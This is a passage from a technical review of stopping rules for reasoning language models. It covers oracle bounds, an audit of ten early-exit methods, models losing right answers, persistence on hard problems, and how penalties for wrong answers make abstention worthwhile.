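Using questions that are hard to guess doesn't fully prevent lucky answers from raising the oracle's accuracy, because an oracle that can exit after any sentence has many attempts. If each of 300 exits had an independent 1-in-200 chance of a lucky answer, at least one would be right 78% of the time. Answers from the same trace are far less independent than this, because they share most of their reasoning.

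In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) argue that luck isn't the main explanation. They studied models that reason about images, and counted how often a model could give the right answer partway through a trace but ended on a wrong one. This happened on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions. Random guessing should produce the opposite pattern, since it's easier to guess right with only a few options. However, only questions that the model ends up getting wrong can count towards these rates, so harder questions tend to raise them in either format. The result is evidence against pure guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the oracle's gain is real.

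Sampling several answers at each exit gives a better measure. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded traces from six models, 16 for each of 963 questions. They forced exits about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each one. Their oracle picks the exit with the highest share of right answers, so a single lucky answer counts for much less. On average, the oracle's accuracy was 9.03 points higher than the accuracy of answers forced at the end of the trace, and 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the exit it chose.

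For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model that Song and colleagues used, the gain was much smaller with repeated answers:

| Benchmark | Gain with one answer after each sentence | Gain with 16 answers every 256 tokens or so |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4.5 points | 1.2 points |
| AIME | 9.6 points (2024), 17.1 points (2025) | 2.5 points (2024 to 2026) |

Some of the difference may come from the finer spacing of exits in the earlier experiment, or from chance, since each AIME has only 30 problems.

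Accuracy estimated from 16 answers per exit is still noisy. If a model had exactly a 50% chance of being right at each of 20 exits, the best-scoring exit would on average have 73% correct answers, an apparent gain of 23 points that no rule could achieve. This noise may explain part of the 17-point average gain that Guan and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, whose questions have four options. On MATH-500, the average gain was 1.8 points.

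Guan and colleagues also recalculated the overall gain using fewer of their recorded answers. It was 11.07 points with 4 answers per exit, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with 16. These figures fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers, which is how sampling noise usually shrinks. If the line continued, the gain with unlimited answers would be about 7 points. This rough extrapolation suggests that noise accounts for at least a fifth of the 9-point gain.

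Another way to remove the luck is to choose the exit using one set of answers and score it using a second set. In the four-option example, this oracle would pick a budget where the first guess was right, but a new guess there would be right 25% of the time, which is the true accuracy of guessing. *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to a related problem, finding the best place to restart a trace, and the oracle's success rate was still 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best rule based only on position. The method can understate the possible gain when the oracle has only one answer to choose by, because it then often misses the best place.

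### Between the two bounds

The bounds are easiest to compare on gpt-oss-20b, which writes short answers, so the length of the answer matters less. Take λ = 10⁻⁵ again, or one percentage point of accuracy per 1,000 tokens. On MATH-500, the oracle of Guan and colleagues gained 1.7 points of accuracy for this model, and 45% of its 1,400 thinking tokens came after the chosen exit. That is a gain in payoff of about 0.017 + 0.006 = 0.023. (An even earlier exit would rarely pay. One fewer right answer out of 16 loses as much as 6,250 tokens save at this price.)

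The controller that Ehab and colleagues trained gained 0.003 over natural stopping on the same model and benchmark. The regret of natural stopping there is therefore between about 0.003 and 0.023 per question, or 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. On AIME, the controller did worse than natural stopping, so its result is no evidence of regret, although the oracle gained roughly 0.06.

Part of the gap between the bounds comes from luck and foresight, which a better stopping rule could not remove. In the earlier worked example, seeing the future was worth 0.096 per question even though all the probabilities were known exactly. The rest of the gap is regret that a better rule could remove, but nobody has measured how large it is.

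A second oracle from Guan and colleagues must choose one token limit for each question and apply it to all 16 traces, so it can't exploit a lucky answer on a single trace. Average accuracy was 72% at the end of the traces, 76% with this oracle, and 81% when the oracle could choose a different exit for each trace. The second oracle still uses the answer key to find the questions where a model does better with less thinking, so a real rule can't get the 4-point gain this way either. But 76% isn't an upper bound, because a real rule can respond to what each trace contains and a fixed limit can't.

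The token savings need a similar correction, because a model can keep working on the problem in its answer. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each answer and counted only the thinking tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still scored 82% on MATH-500 with no thinking. The model may therefore use some of the 82% of its thinking tokens that come after the best exit for work it would otherwise do in its answer.

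### How single decisions add up to regret

A stopping rule decides many times on each trace, and most of its mistakes matter very little. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, prove an exact version of this for a related problem, in which a program decides how many tools from a ranked list to give an AI agent. The payoff has the familiar form, the value of having the right tools minus their cost. At each point, let Δ be the payoff of stopping now minus the best payoff available later. Stopping is right if Δ is zero or positive, and continuing is right if it is negative. The total regret is then

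regret = sum of |Δ| over the wrong decisions

The proof uses only the payoffs at successive stopping points, so it also applies to a recorded trace. Suppose the payoffs of answering at four successive points are 0.40, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.60:

| Where the model stops | Wrong decisions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| First point | Stopping at the first, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second point | None | 0 |
| Third point | Continuing at the second, 0.01 | 0.01 |
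| Fourth point | Continuing at the second, 0.01, and at the third, 0.29 | 0.30 |

One wrong decision might lose 0.50 and another only 0.01. If Δ is A minus the continuation value, the same sum gives the expected regret against the optimal stopping rule, which can't see the future.

The share of correct stop-or-continue decisions is therefore a poor measure of a stopping rule. At λ = 10⁻⁵, a rule that runs 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.01, even if it makes a hundred wrong decisions. A rule whose only mistake is to stop when further reasoning would have added 20 points, net of the token penalty, loses 0.20.

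Feng and colleagues trained their program to weight each mistake by the payoff it loses. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, it beat a program that predicts whether the current tools are sufficient and then applies a threshold in all ten combinations of tool rankings and costs. A well-tuned threshold that accounted for each tool's cost came close in some of them.

### Ten stopping rules on the same traces

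The audit replayed each recorded trace through ten published stopping methods, on five models and eight benchmarks, so that every method processed the same text. When a method signaled a stop, the model wrote its final answer from the trace up to that point. The token count included the final answer and any trial answers the method used to choose when to stop.

No method was best in every setting. On mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b, Statistical Early Exit, which tracks the model's uncertainty, kept the full accuracy of 82.4% but saved few tokens. DEER and EntroCut, an entropy-based method, used far fewer tokens but scored 77.3%. On factual questions, the same two methods lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to about 46%, below the 52.4% it scored without thinking.

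The researchers also scored each method by comparing its token use with the oracle's at a range of accuracy targets. A method that matched the oracle at every target would score 1, and the highest score any method got was 0.468. The scores are low partly because the oracle benefits from luck, and some of the targets can't be reached without it. Each method ran with much the same settings throughout, so better tuning might improve some results.

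The researchers sorted the failures on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B by cause. For most methods, the most common cause was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. Less often, the model lost a right answer for good before the method stopped it, or switched repeatedly between right and wrong answers. Models may often think for too long when left alone, but a rule added to correct this can easily do more harm than good, because at λ = 10⁻⁵ one premature stop can lower the score as much as tens of thousands of unnecessary tokens.

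### One method, two very different results

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict, from a model's hidden states, whether the model has already reached its final answer. The training traces cover mathematics, programming and science. A separate model marked where in each trace the final answer first appeared as the result of the reasoning, whether or not it was right. The method ends a trace when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

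The table shows average accuracy on the four benchmarks that the project page, *Terminator*, covers, followed by the audit's results on mathematics and science. (The page gives overall figures of 72.6% and 78.0% for TERMINATOR, but these don't match its results for the separate benchmarks, which average 73.8% and 75.5%.)

| Measured by | Model | No thinking | TERMINATOR | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
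| Nagle and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| Nagle and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 55.2% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| Audit | Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 63.3% | 82.1% |
| Audit | Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% | 57.2% | 80.2% |
| Audit | gpt-oss-20b | 38.1% | 45.0% | 82.4% |
| Audit | R1-Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 28.6% | 76.6% |
| Audit | Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% | 30.2% | 60.4% |

TERMINATOR shortened responses by about a third in the original tests, but in the audit, R1-Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B performed hardly better with it than without thinking.

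The audit covered different models, so its researchers had to retrain TERMINATOR. They used only mathematics problems, and they labelled the nearest valid exit they could find instead of the place where the final answer first appeared. The narrower training data probably doesn't explain the collapse, because TERMINATOR mostly stopped too early in the audit, whereas it tended to stop too late when Nagle and colleagues trained it on one subject and tested it on another. The new labels are a likelier cause. A model can sometimes answer correctly from a prefix that doesn't yet contain the solution, and a program trained on such exits will learn to stop too soon. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the original version, but it does show that the method is easy to get wrong.

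The original results also vary between benchmarks in ways the averages don't show. TERMINATOR raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy only on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 76.0% to 83.3%, and lowered it by 1.3 to 6.0 points on the other three. Full reasoning seems to have worked unusually badly on HumanEval, since the model scored higher, 78.3%, without thinking. For Qwen3-8B, the payoff at λ = 10⁻⁵ rose by 0.022 on MATH-500 and fell on the other three benchmarks.

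Nagle and colleagues report that accuracy stays constant if the model stops at any point after its final answer first appears, and that TERMINATOR comes close to this ideal exit. Their oracle uses the model's own final answer as the target, so it can't gain accuracy by stopping on a lucky guess. It also misses cases where the model reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

### How often models lose a right answer

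To measure such losses, the audit took each right answer that a stopping method produced and checked the answers that other methods produced later on the same trace. The table shows the percentage of those later answers that were wrong.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
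| MATH-500 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 13.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 17.3 | 19.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 6.0 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 11.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.7 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| HaluEval | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 20.6 | 3.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 10.1 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 12.5 |

On the first three benchmarks, all mathematics, right answers are fairly stable for every model except perhaps Gemma 4 E4B. Models generally lose right answers more often when they pick from a list or answer yes or no, where the first right answer may have been a guess. Guessing can't explain the losses on LiveCodeBench, because a random program won't pass the tests.

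The researchers then tested whether the reversals were only noise. They picked random exits along each trace, sampled eight answers at each, and found the never-falling accuracy curve that best fit those answers. They simulated how many apparent reversals sampling noise would produce if that curve were true, and the real traces had more. Over all pairs of an earlier and a later exit, accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points more than noise would explain, counting pairs where accuracy rose as zero. The largest excess was 3.6 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA.

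So further reasoning sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones, but this effect is small on average, and accuracy still rises with more reasoning. Guan and colleagues similarly found that late in a trace, most steps leave accuracy unchanged. Among the steps that do change it, decreases become more common relative to increases and sometimes outnumber them.

Some reversals are easy to see in the text. On one TruthfulQA question, gpt-oss-20b first judged both A and B to be correct. It then thought of an exception involving trade secrets, rejected A and chose B alone, which was wrong. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which R1-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on AIME problems. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. In one, it counted 220 arrangements correctly, decided to double-check, and changed the count to 198.

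Other reversals don't show up in the written reasoning. In a small sample from the audit, 14 traces had permanently lost a right answer, but the text moved away from that answer in only four. In seven, the text kept the same choice even though forced exits had started to give wrong answers, and three were unclear. In traces that switched back and forth, the written answer didn't change in 23 of 56 reversals. A forced exit therefore doesn't always give the answer the model has settled on, and some apparent loss of knowledge is measurement error.

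### What a forced exit leaves behind

The audit measured how often models keep reasoning after a forced exit by searching their final answers for reopened thinking tags and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". Nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early exits contained one of these signs, and the share stayed high for exits along much of the trace. For Gemma 4 E4B, the share peaked at about 20% and then fell almost to zero, while gpt-oss-20b showed almost no signs at any exit point. The search will miscount some ordinary uses of "actually", but such errors are unlikely to explain differences this large between models. A stopping rule may save fewer tokens on a model like Qwen3.5-4B than the length of the trace suggests, because the model may continue reasoning in its answer.

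An answer can also be right without the reasoning to support it. The researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to rate from 10 to 100 how well the remaining reasoning justified the final answer. They compared four stopping methods with full reasoning on four models and four benchmarks. Among right answers, the stopped traces scored lower on average in 63 of the 64 comparisons. Many of the differences were modest, such as with DEER on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3.5-4B's average fell from 93.9 to 90.3. The largest drops came from the retrained TERMINATOR, which lowered gpt-oss-20b's average on the same benchmark from 85.2 to 25.3.

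We should expect some decline, because a shorter trace leaves out checks that a judge would give credit for. But a drop of 60 points suggests that many of those right answers were guesses, or came from knowledge that the model had not yet written down. The scores can't distinguish between the two, because they measure only how convincing the visible text is. In either case, someone who has to check the answer doesn't have the full argument for it.

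## Whether models persist on the problems where persistence pays

Two models with the same average trace length can differ greatly in how well they use their tokens. A model with a good stopping rule uses few tokens on easy problems and on problems it has almost no chance of solving, and many on hard problems where progress is likely.

### How the best length changes with difficulty

Suppose a model either can or cannot solve a given problem. If it can, every 1,000 tokens of reasoning have a 20% chance of producing the answer, and the model identifies the answer when it appears. If it can't, more reasoning doesn't help and a guess is always wrong. Suppose also that another 1,000 tokens are worth using only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point. Continuing is then worthwhile as long as there is at least a 5% chance that the model can solve the problem,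 since 20% of 5% is 1%.

Each unsuccessful 1,000 tokens lowers that chance. If it starts at 50%, it falls to 44% after the first 1,000 tokens. After 14,000 tokens it is below 5%, and the model should give up.

| Chance at the start that the problem is within reach | When the best rule gives up | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | 5,000 tokens |
| 90% | After 24,000 tokens | 6,900 tokens |
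| 50% | After 14,000 tokens | 9,400 tokens |
| 10% | After 4,000 tokens | 3,900 tokens |
| 4% | At once | 0 tokens |

The average length first rises because more traces run until the model gives up, then falls because the model gives up sooner.

The same thing happens if harder problems only slow the model down. Suppose the model is certain to solve a problem eventually, but each 1,000 tokens has only a 2% chance of producing the answer. It needs 50,000 tokens on average, and they are still worth generating. If the chance is below 1%, the model should not start.

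When there is no penalty for using more tokens, as when the reward depends only on correctness, the length never falls, because even a tiny chance of success justifies more work.

### People and models slow down on the same problems

De Varda and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem and compared the people's response times with the models' token counts. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least work for both, and the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles about how coloured grids change, took the most. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 among the averages for the seven kinds.

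Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, repeated the comparison with 120 people and 160 questions about which of two explanations better fits a short story. The difficulty of these questions doesn't show in their form, so a model can't simply write more when a question looks complicated. Adjusted for question length, the correlation with human response times among the reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20, and its difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 could be due to chance. Single traces are also noisy, and averaging 25 per question, sampled at the recommended temperature, raised gpt-oss-20b's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

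The pattern extends to judgments with no right answer. In Davidson's *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026), 1,854 people and six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, chose which of two posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens. But for individual decisions, the correlation between human time and model tokens was only 0.15 to 0.19.

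These results support the rising part of the predicted curve. They provide little evidence about the falling part, because a person's average time on a problem mixes attempts that ended early with long ones.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini used more thinking tokens as puzzles became more complex, up to a point. Beyond that point, they failed to solve the puzzles and their token use fell, even though they were well below their token limits. A good stopping rule would produce this decline, which the paper calls counterintuitive, if the puzzles were hopeless for the models. The decline would also occur if the models gave up on puzzles they could have solved with more work.

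Smaller models show less of a fall. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Each model wrote the most on questions it failed all ten times. On the MATH questions that the DeepSeek model always failed, its responses averaged 7,387 tokens when DeepScaleR sometimes succeeded and 6,500 when DeepScaleR always failed too. Su and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as a failure to recognize difficulty, but they could also be shorter because the model gave up earlier on the more hopeless questions. The limit of about 8,000 tokens also left little room for the averages to differ.

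### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

A correlation across problems can't show which attempts a model or a person continues. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, therefore compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The data come from de Varda and colleagues' release and three earlier studies of people:

- H-ARC, with 400 puzzles of the ARC type and 4,091 human attempts
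- INTUIT, with 144 short stories that call for physical or social intuition and 1,536 human attempts
- Cortes, with 86 problems about relations between things and 20,052 human attempts

The six reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Wang fits a regression to the logarithm of the time or token count, with a separate baseline for each problem so that problems that generally take longer don't distort the comparison. The table shows how much longer (positive) or shorter (negative) successful attempts were than failed ones, in log units.

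| Task | People alone | Models alone | Models minus people, fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On H-ARC, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 24% shorter than their failed ones. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (difference −0.66, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.50). This difference is larger than the gap between the two separate results because the combined fit uses the same baseline for people and models on each problem.

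The Cortes result is much less clear. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. The difference of −0.97 appears only in the combined fit, where the baselines are set mostly by the human attempts because there are far more of them. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so the result depends on very few failures.

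In the human H-ARC data, the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 grid edits, and the slowest quarter had 79. Wang suggests that people persist selectively, ending some attempts early and working hard on others. But the data don't identify the participants. Patient people may both work longer and succeed more often, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody judged a puzzle hopeless.

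The model data have a similar gap because they include only one attempt per model on each problem. The models-alone figures therefore compare different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. The four models with the most H-ARC data also solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles that Wang could score them on, so most of their long traces were on puzzles near or beyond the limit of their ability.

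Repeated sampling provides some of this missing evidence for small models on mathematics. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports an experiment with ten attempts at each of 150 problems, excluding problems where the answers were all right or all wrong. On the same problem, wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 5,910 for the 7B version. When Su and colleagues sorted the 1.5B model's ten responses to each MATH question by length, the second-shortest responses were the most accurate. Token limits can't explain the whole pattern, because longer responses are more often wrong even when they finish before the limit, according to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), although that comparison mixes questions of different difficulty.

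### Why long failures can come from a good rule

Even the best stopping rule can produce failures that are much longer than successes. In the earlier example, the problem starts with a 50% chance of being within reach. If it is within reach, the model finds the answer in 96% of attempts, after 4,400 tokens on average, and gives up after exactly 14,000 tokens in the other 4%. The failures are about three times as long because the model stops as soon as it finds the answer and otherwise continues until it gives up.

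A stopping rule has to be applied before the outcome is known, so it should be judged by whether continuing was worthwhile given the information available at the time. Wang makes the same point using the value of computation, and adds that further work might offer the same expected improvement to a person and a model but differ in value between them. A person who keeps working while stuck gives up other uses of their time, whereas a correctness-only reward doesn't penalize a model for continuing, so training may favour long failed attempts.

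The text of failed traces gives some evidence that they contain less useful work. At equal length, failed H-ARC traces had 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters than successful ones. In failed Cortes traces, the share of five-word sequences that were repeated was 7.4 points higher. A stopping rule could use these signs, but they don't prove that further work was hopeless, since a model may also hesitate just before it finds a mistake. The small savings that stopping controllers achieved on AIME could mean that long work often helps on those problems, or that the controllers can't recognize when it doesn't.

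### Choosing a method is different from choosing when to stop

*Resource rationality* is the idea that a reasoner with limited capacity makes the best use of it by weighing the expected benefit of thinking against the time and computation it takes. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, claim that this behaviour emerges in language models even when the training reward doesn't penalize computation.

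The researchers gave models records of trials with 3 to 16 variables. In each problem, two of the variables determined the outcome through a known logical function, and the model had to find the pair. It could test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross out the pairs that each one ruled out. Another language model read the traces and classified the method used in each. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 86% of a sample they classified by hand.

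DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables, and ruled out pairs more often when there were many. This makes sense, because 3 variables form 3 pairs but 16 variables form 120. The models switched methods less often for functions where one trial rules out few pairs, and the Qwen model hardly switched at all. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next's non-reasoning version also switched methods as the number of variables grew.

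The experiment shows that models adapt their method to the problem. It doesn't test whether they stop at the right time, because the researchers neither penalised token use nor checked whether the models could have answered as accurately with less work. The traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model came from problems with findable answers, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed near 100%, so the results don't show whether models give up on hopeless problems. Rewarding only correctness could also favour crossing out pairs, since checking 120 pairs one by one leaves more room for mistakes. The change of method is therefore weak evidence that the models weigh accuracy against token use.

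### Abandoning a good approach too early

A model can also fail to persist within a trace, by dropping a promising approach for another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this *underthinking* in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They searched the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 for words that mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Wrong answers had 225% more tokens than right ones, and the models changed approach 418% more often in them.

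Underthinking differs from premature stopping because the trace continues after the model changes approach. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview dropped a workable first idea after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more, and ended with a guess. A stopping rule only decides when to end the trace, so even the best one couldn't have made the model return to its first idea. Premature stopping is closer to what Anderson and colleagues (2025) saw on a set of radio puzzles, where models wrote "I give up" partway through their reasoning.

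Frequent changes could also mean that a model has no good idea to pursue. To separate the two explanations, Wang, Liu and colleagues had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could lead to the right answer. The judges approved at least one abandoned approach in over 70% of wrong responses. But they had seen the correct answer, and in a test they wrongly approved 18% of the bad approaches. If such errors were independent, a response with seven bad approaches would have a 75% chance of at least one false approval. Judging errors alone could therefore account for much of the 70%.

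Making a model change approach less often is a better test of whether it abandons approaches too early. Researchers made words like "alternatively" less likely by lowering their scores during the first 600 tokens of each approach. On the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, this raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy from 38.3% to 44.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Some changes of approach were therefore harmful, at least in the weaker model.

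*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes only when a model abandons an approach that looks promising. A second model, trained to rate reasoning steps, scores the abandoned approach. If the score is above 0.70, the program deletes the change of approach and inserts a prompt to explore the original idea further, at most three times per problem. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B's responses also became 6% shorter on average.

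Intervening at every change, with the same limit of three, lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 20.0% to 18.9%. Persistence seems to help only when the approach is good, but the size of the benefit is doubtful. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, QwQ-32B scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, worse than without intervention. All five models did best at exactly 0.70, and there is no obvious reason why such a small change should matter. The paper describes the five models' SmartSwitch scores on AIME in the main results as averages over 32 responses, but every score equals a whole number of problems out of 30, as a single run would produce.

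### Testing persistence with random token budgets

To find out whether long work pays, Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random. A researcher would run the same model on the same problem many times, with a randomly chosen limit each time, and use one standard procedure to obtain an answer when the reasoning ends or reaches the limit. The quantity to measure is

p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

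This is the chance of a right answer when the researcher sets the budget B to b tokens. The "do" distinguishes this from ordinary data, where the model determines the length.

If accuracy rises with the token budget, further reasoning helps on average, even if many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while traces keep growing, the extra tokens do little. Neither result alone shows that a model divides its tokens badly among problems, because that requires comparing the gains on different problems.

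Suppose that a model usually stops after 6,000 tokens on one group of problems, where 4,000 more would raise its accuracy by 8 percentage points. On a second group of the same size, it usually writes 20,000 tokens, and the last 4,000 add only half a point. Moving 4,000 tokens per problem from the second group to the first would raise average accuracy across both groups by 3.75 points without using more tokens in total. No single value per token could justify the model's stopping points on both groups. Stopping early on the first makes sense only if 1,000 tokens are worth more than 2 points of accuracy, and continuing on the second makes sense only if they are worth less than about 0.13.

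A budget can shorten a trace but can't lengthen it. To measure the gain on the first group, the researcher would also have to extend traces, for example by budget forcing, which changes the text as well as its length. Shortening traces is easier because, if the model isn't told its budget, the researcher can cut off recorded traces and force an answer instead of running the model again.

The effort setting that some models offer is a poor substitute for a controlled budget. Hu and Wang tried low, medium and high effort with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six kinds of reasoning problem. The setting hardly changed trace lengths on arithmetic and changed them only modestly on the other problems, so they interpret it as an upper limit on length.

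Arthur nevertheless found that gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the third of the story questions that people found hardest rose from 53.8% at low effort to 69.2% at high effort, or 8 more right answers out of 52. High effort brought no significant gain on the easiest third. This suggests that extra effort helps more on questions that are hard for people. But the model could still answer most of those questions, so the result doesn't show whether it works too long on questions it can't answer.

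## Stopping on high-stakes questions

So far, the payoff A − λL has counted a wrong answer as zero. Suppose instead that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one loses K. Stopping then has an expected payoff of

(1 + K)A − K − λL

Dividing by 1 + K doesn't change which stopping point is best, and it gives

A − λL/(1 + K) − K/(1 + K)

The last term is the same at every stopping point, so it doesn't affect the decision. The rest is the original payoff with the token price divided by 1 + K. If K is 9, the token price falls to a tenth of its original value relative to accuracy.

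In the earlier example, 5,000 tokens of checking raised A from 95% to 95.2%, which wasn't worthwhile at λ = 10⁻⁵ but becomes so once K exceeds 24. Similarly, an early exit that is worthwhile at a low K can be a net loss at a higher one. On the US medical licensing questions, *ESTAR*'s classifier saved Qwen3-8B about 1,860 tokens per trace and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. At λ = 10⁻⁵ the saved tokens are worth 0.019 and the lost accuracy 0.007 × (1 + K), so full traces are better once K exceeds about 1.7.

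A high K favours longer reasoning only where more tokens still raise A. Where further reasoning tends to turn right answers into wrong ones, a high K also increases the harm from continuing.

### The option to give no answer

Often a model can also say that it doesn't know, and a person or another system takes over. If this *abstention* has a value of 0, answering is better only when (1 + K)A − K is positive, which means

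A > K/(1 + K)

| K | Effective token price when λ = 10⁻⁵ | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point per 1,000 tokens | Any |
| 1 | 0.5 points | 50% |
| 9 | 0.1 points | 90% |
| 99 | 0.01 points | 99% |

At K = 9, a model that answers every licensing question with 77.5% accuracy has an average payoff of −1.25 before token costs, so it would do better never to answer. If handing a question over lowers the payoff by a, the threshold falls to (K − a)/(1 + K). With K = 9 and a = 1 for a specialist's time, the model should answer when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

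Abstention can make further reasoning worth more, because reasoning can then help a model decide whether to answer, even if the answer itself doesn't change. Suppose K is 9 and a model has an answer with an 80% chance of being right. A check has a 0.6 probability of confirming the answer, which would raise that chance to 98%. Otherwise, the chance would fall to 53%. The model's answer stays the same either way. If it has to answer, the check is worth nothing, since the average chance of being right is still 80%. If it can abstain, it answers only after a confirmation, and the check is worth 0.6 × (10 × 0.98 − 9) = 0.48. At λ = 10⁻⁵, that justifies using up to 48,000 tokens on the check.

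Abstention can also make reasoning worth less, because giving up becomes a cheap way out of a hopeless question. The worked example with the states "found" and "lost" shows both effects. Here are its values with K = 9 and the same penalty of 0.05 per step:

| State | Chance of being right now | Answer now | No answer | Go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | **0.15** |
| Lost | 0.30 | −6 | **0** | −0.05 |
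| Start | 0.40 | −5 | 0 | **0.01** |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should answer from "found" and keep thinking from "lost". With a high-stakes penalty, it should instead keep thinking from "found" and abstain from "lost". One more step from "found" raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.92, which makes answering slightly better than abstaining. From "lost", even a successful step raises the chance only to 0.90, where answering is no better than abstaining.

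### When "I don't know" earns nothing

Most benchmarks and training rewards set K to zero. A wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so a guess can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that the great majority of the popular benchmarks it examined score this way. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but it ranks below o4-mini because its accuracy is slightly lower.

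Training experiments show that the reward itself has this effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes models trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −K for a wrong answer. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B almost never abstained with K = 0, and about 15% of its answers were wrong. With K = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and errors fell below 2%. With K = 20, it abstained on everything.

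On competition mathematics, raising K from 0 to 10 reduced Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. If the actual penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, the K = 0 model averages about −0.25 points per problem and the K = 10 model about 0.35. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports the same trade-off for a model trained on one set of medical exam questions and tested on another. Exam questions have a known right answer and usually a short list of options, so it is easier to judge when to abstain on them than in many real cases.

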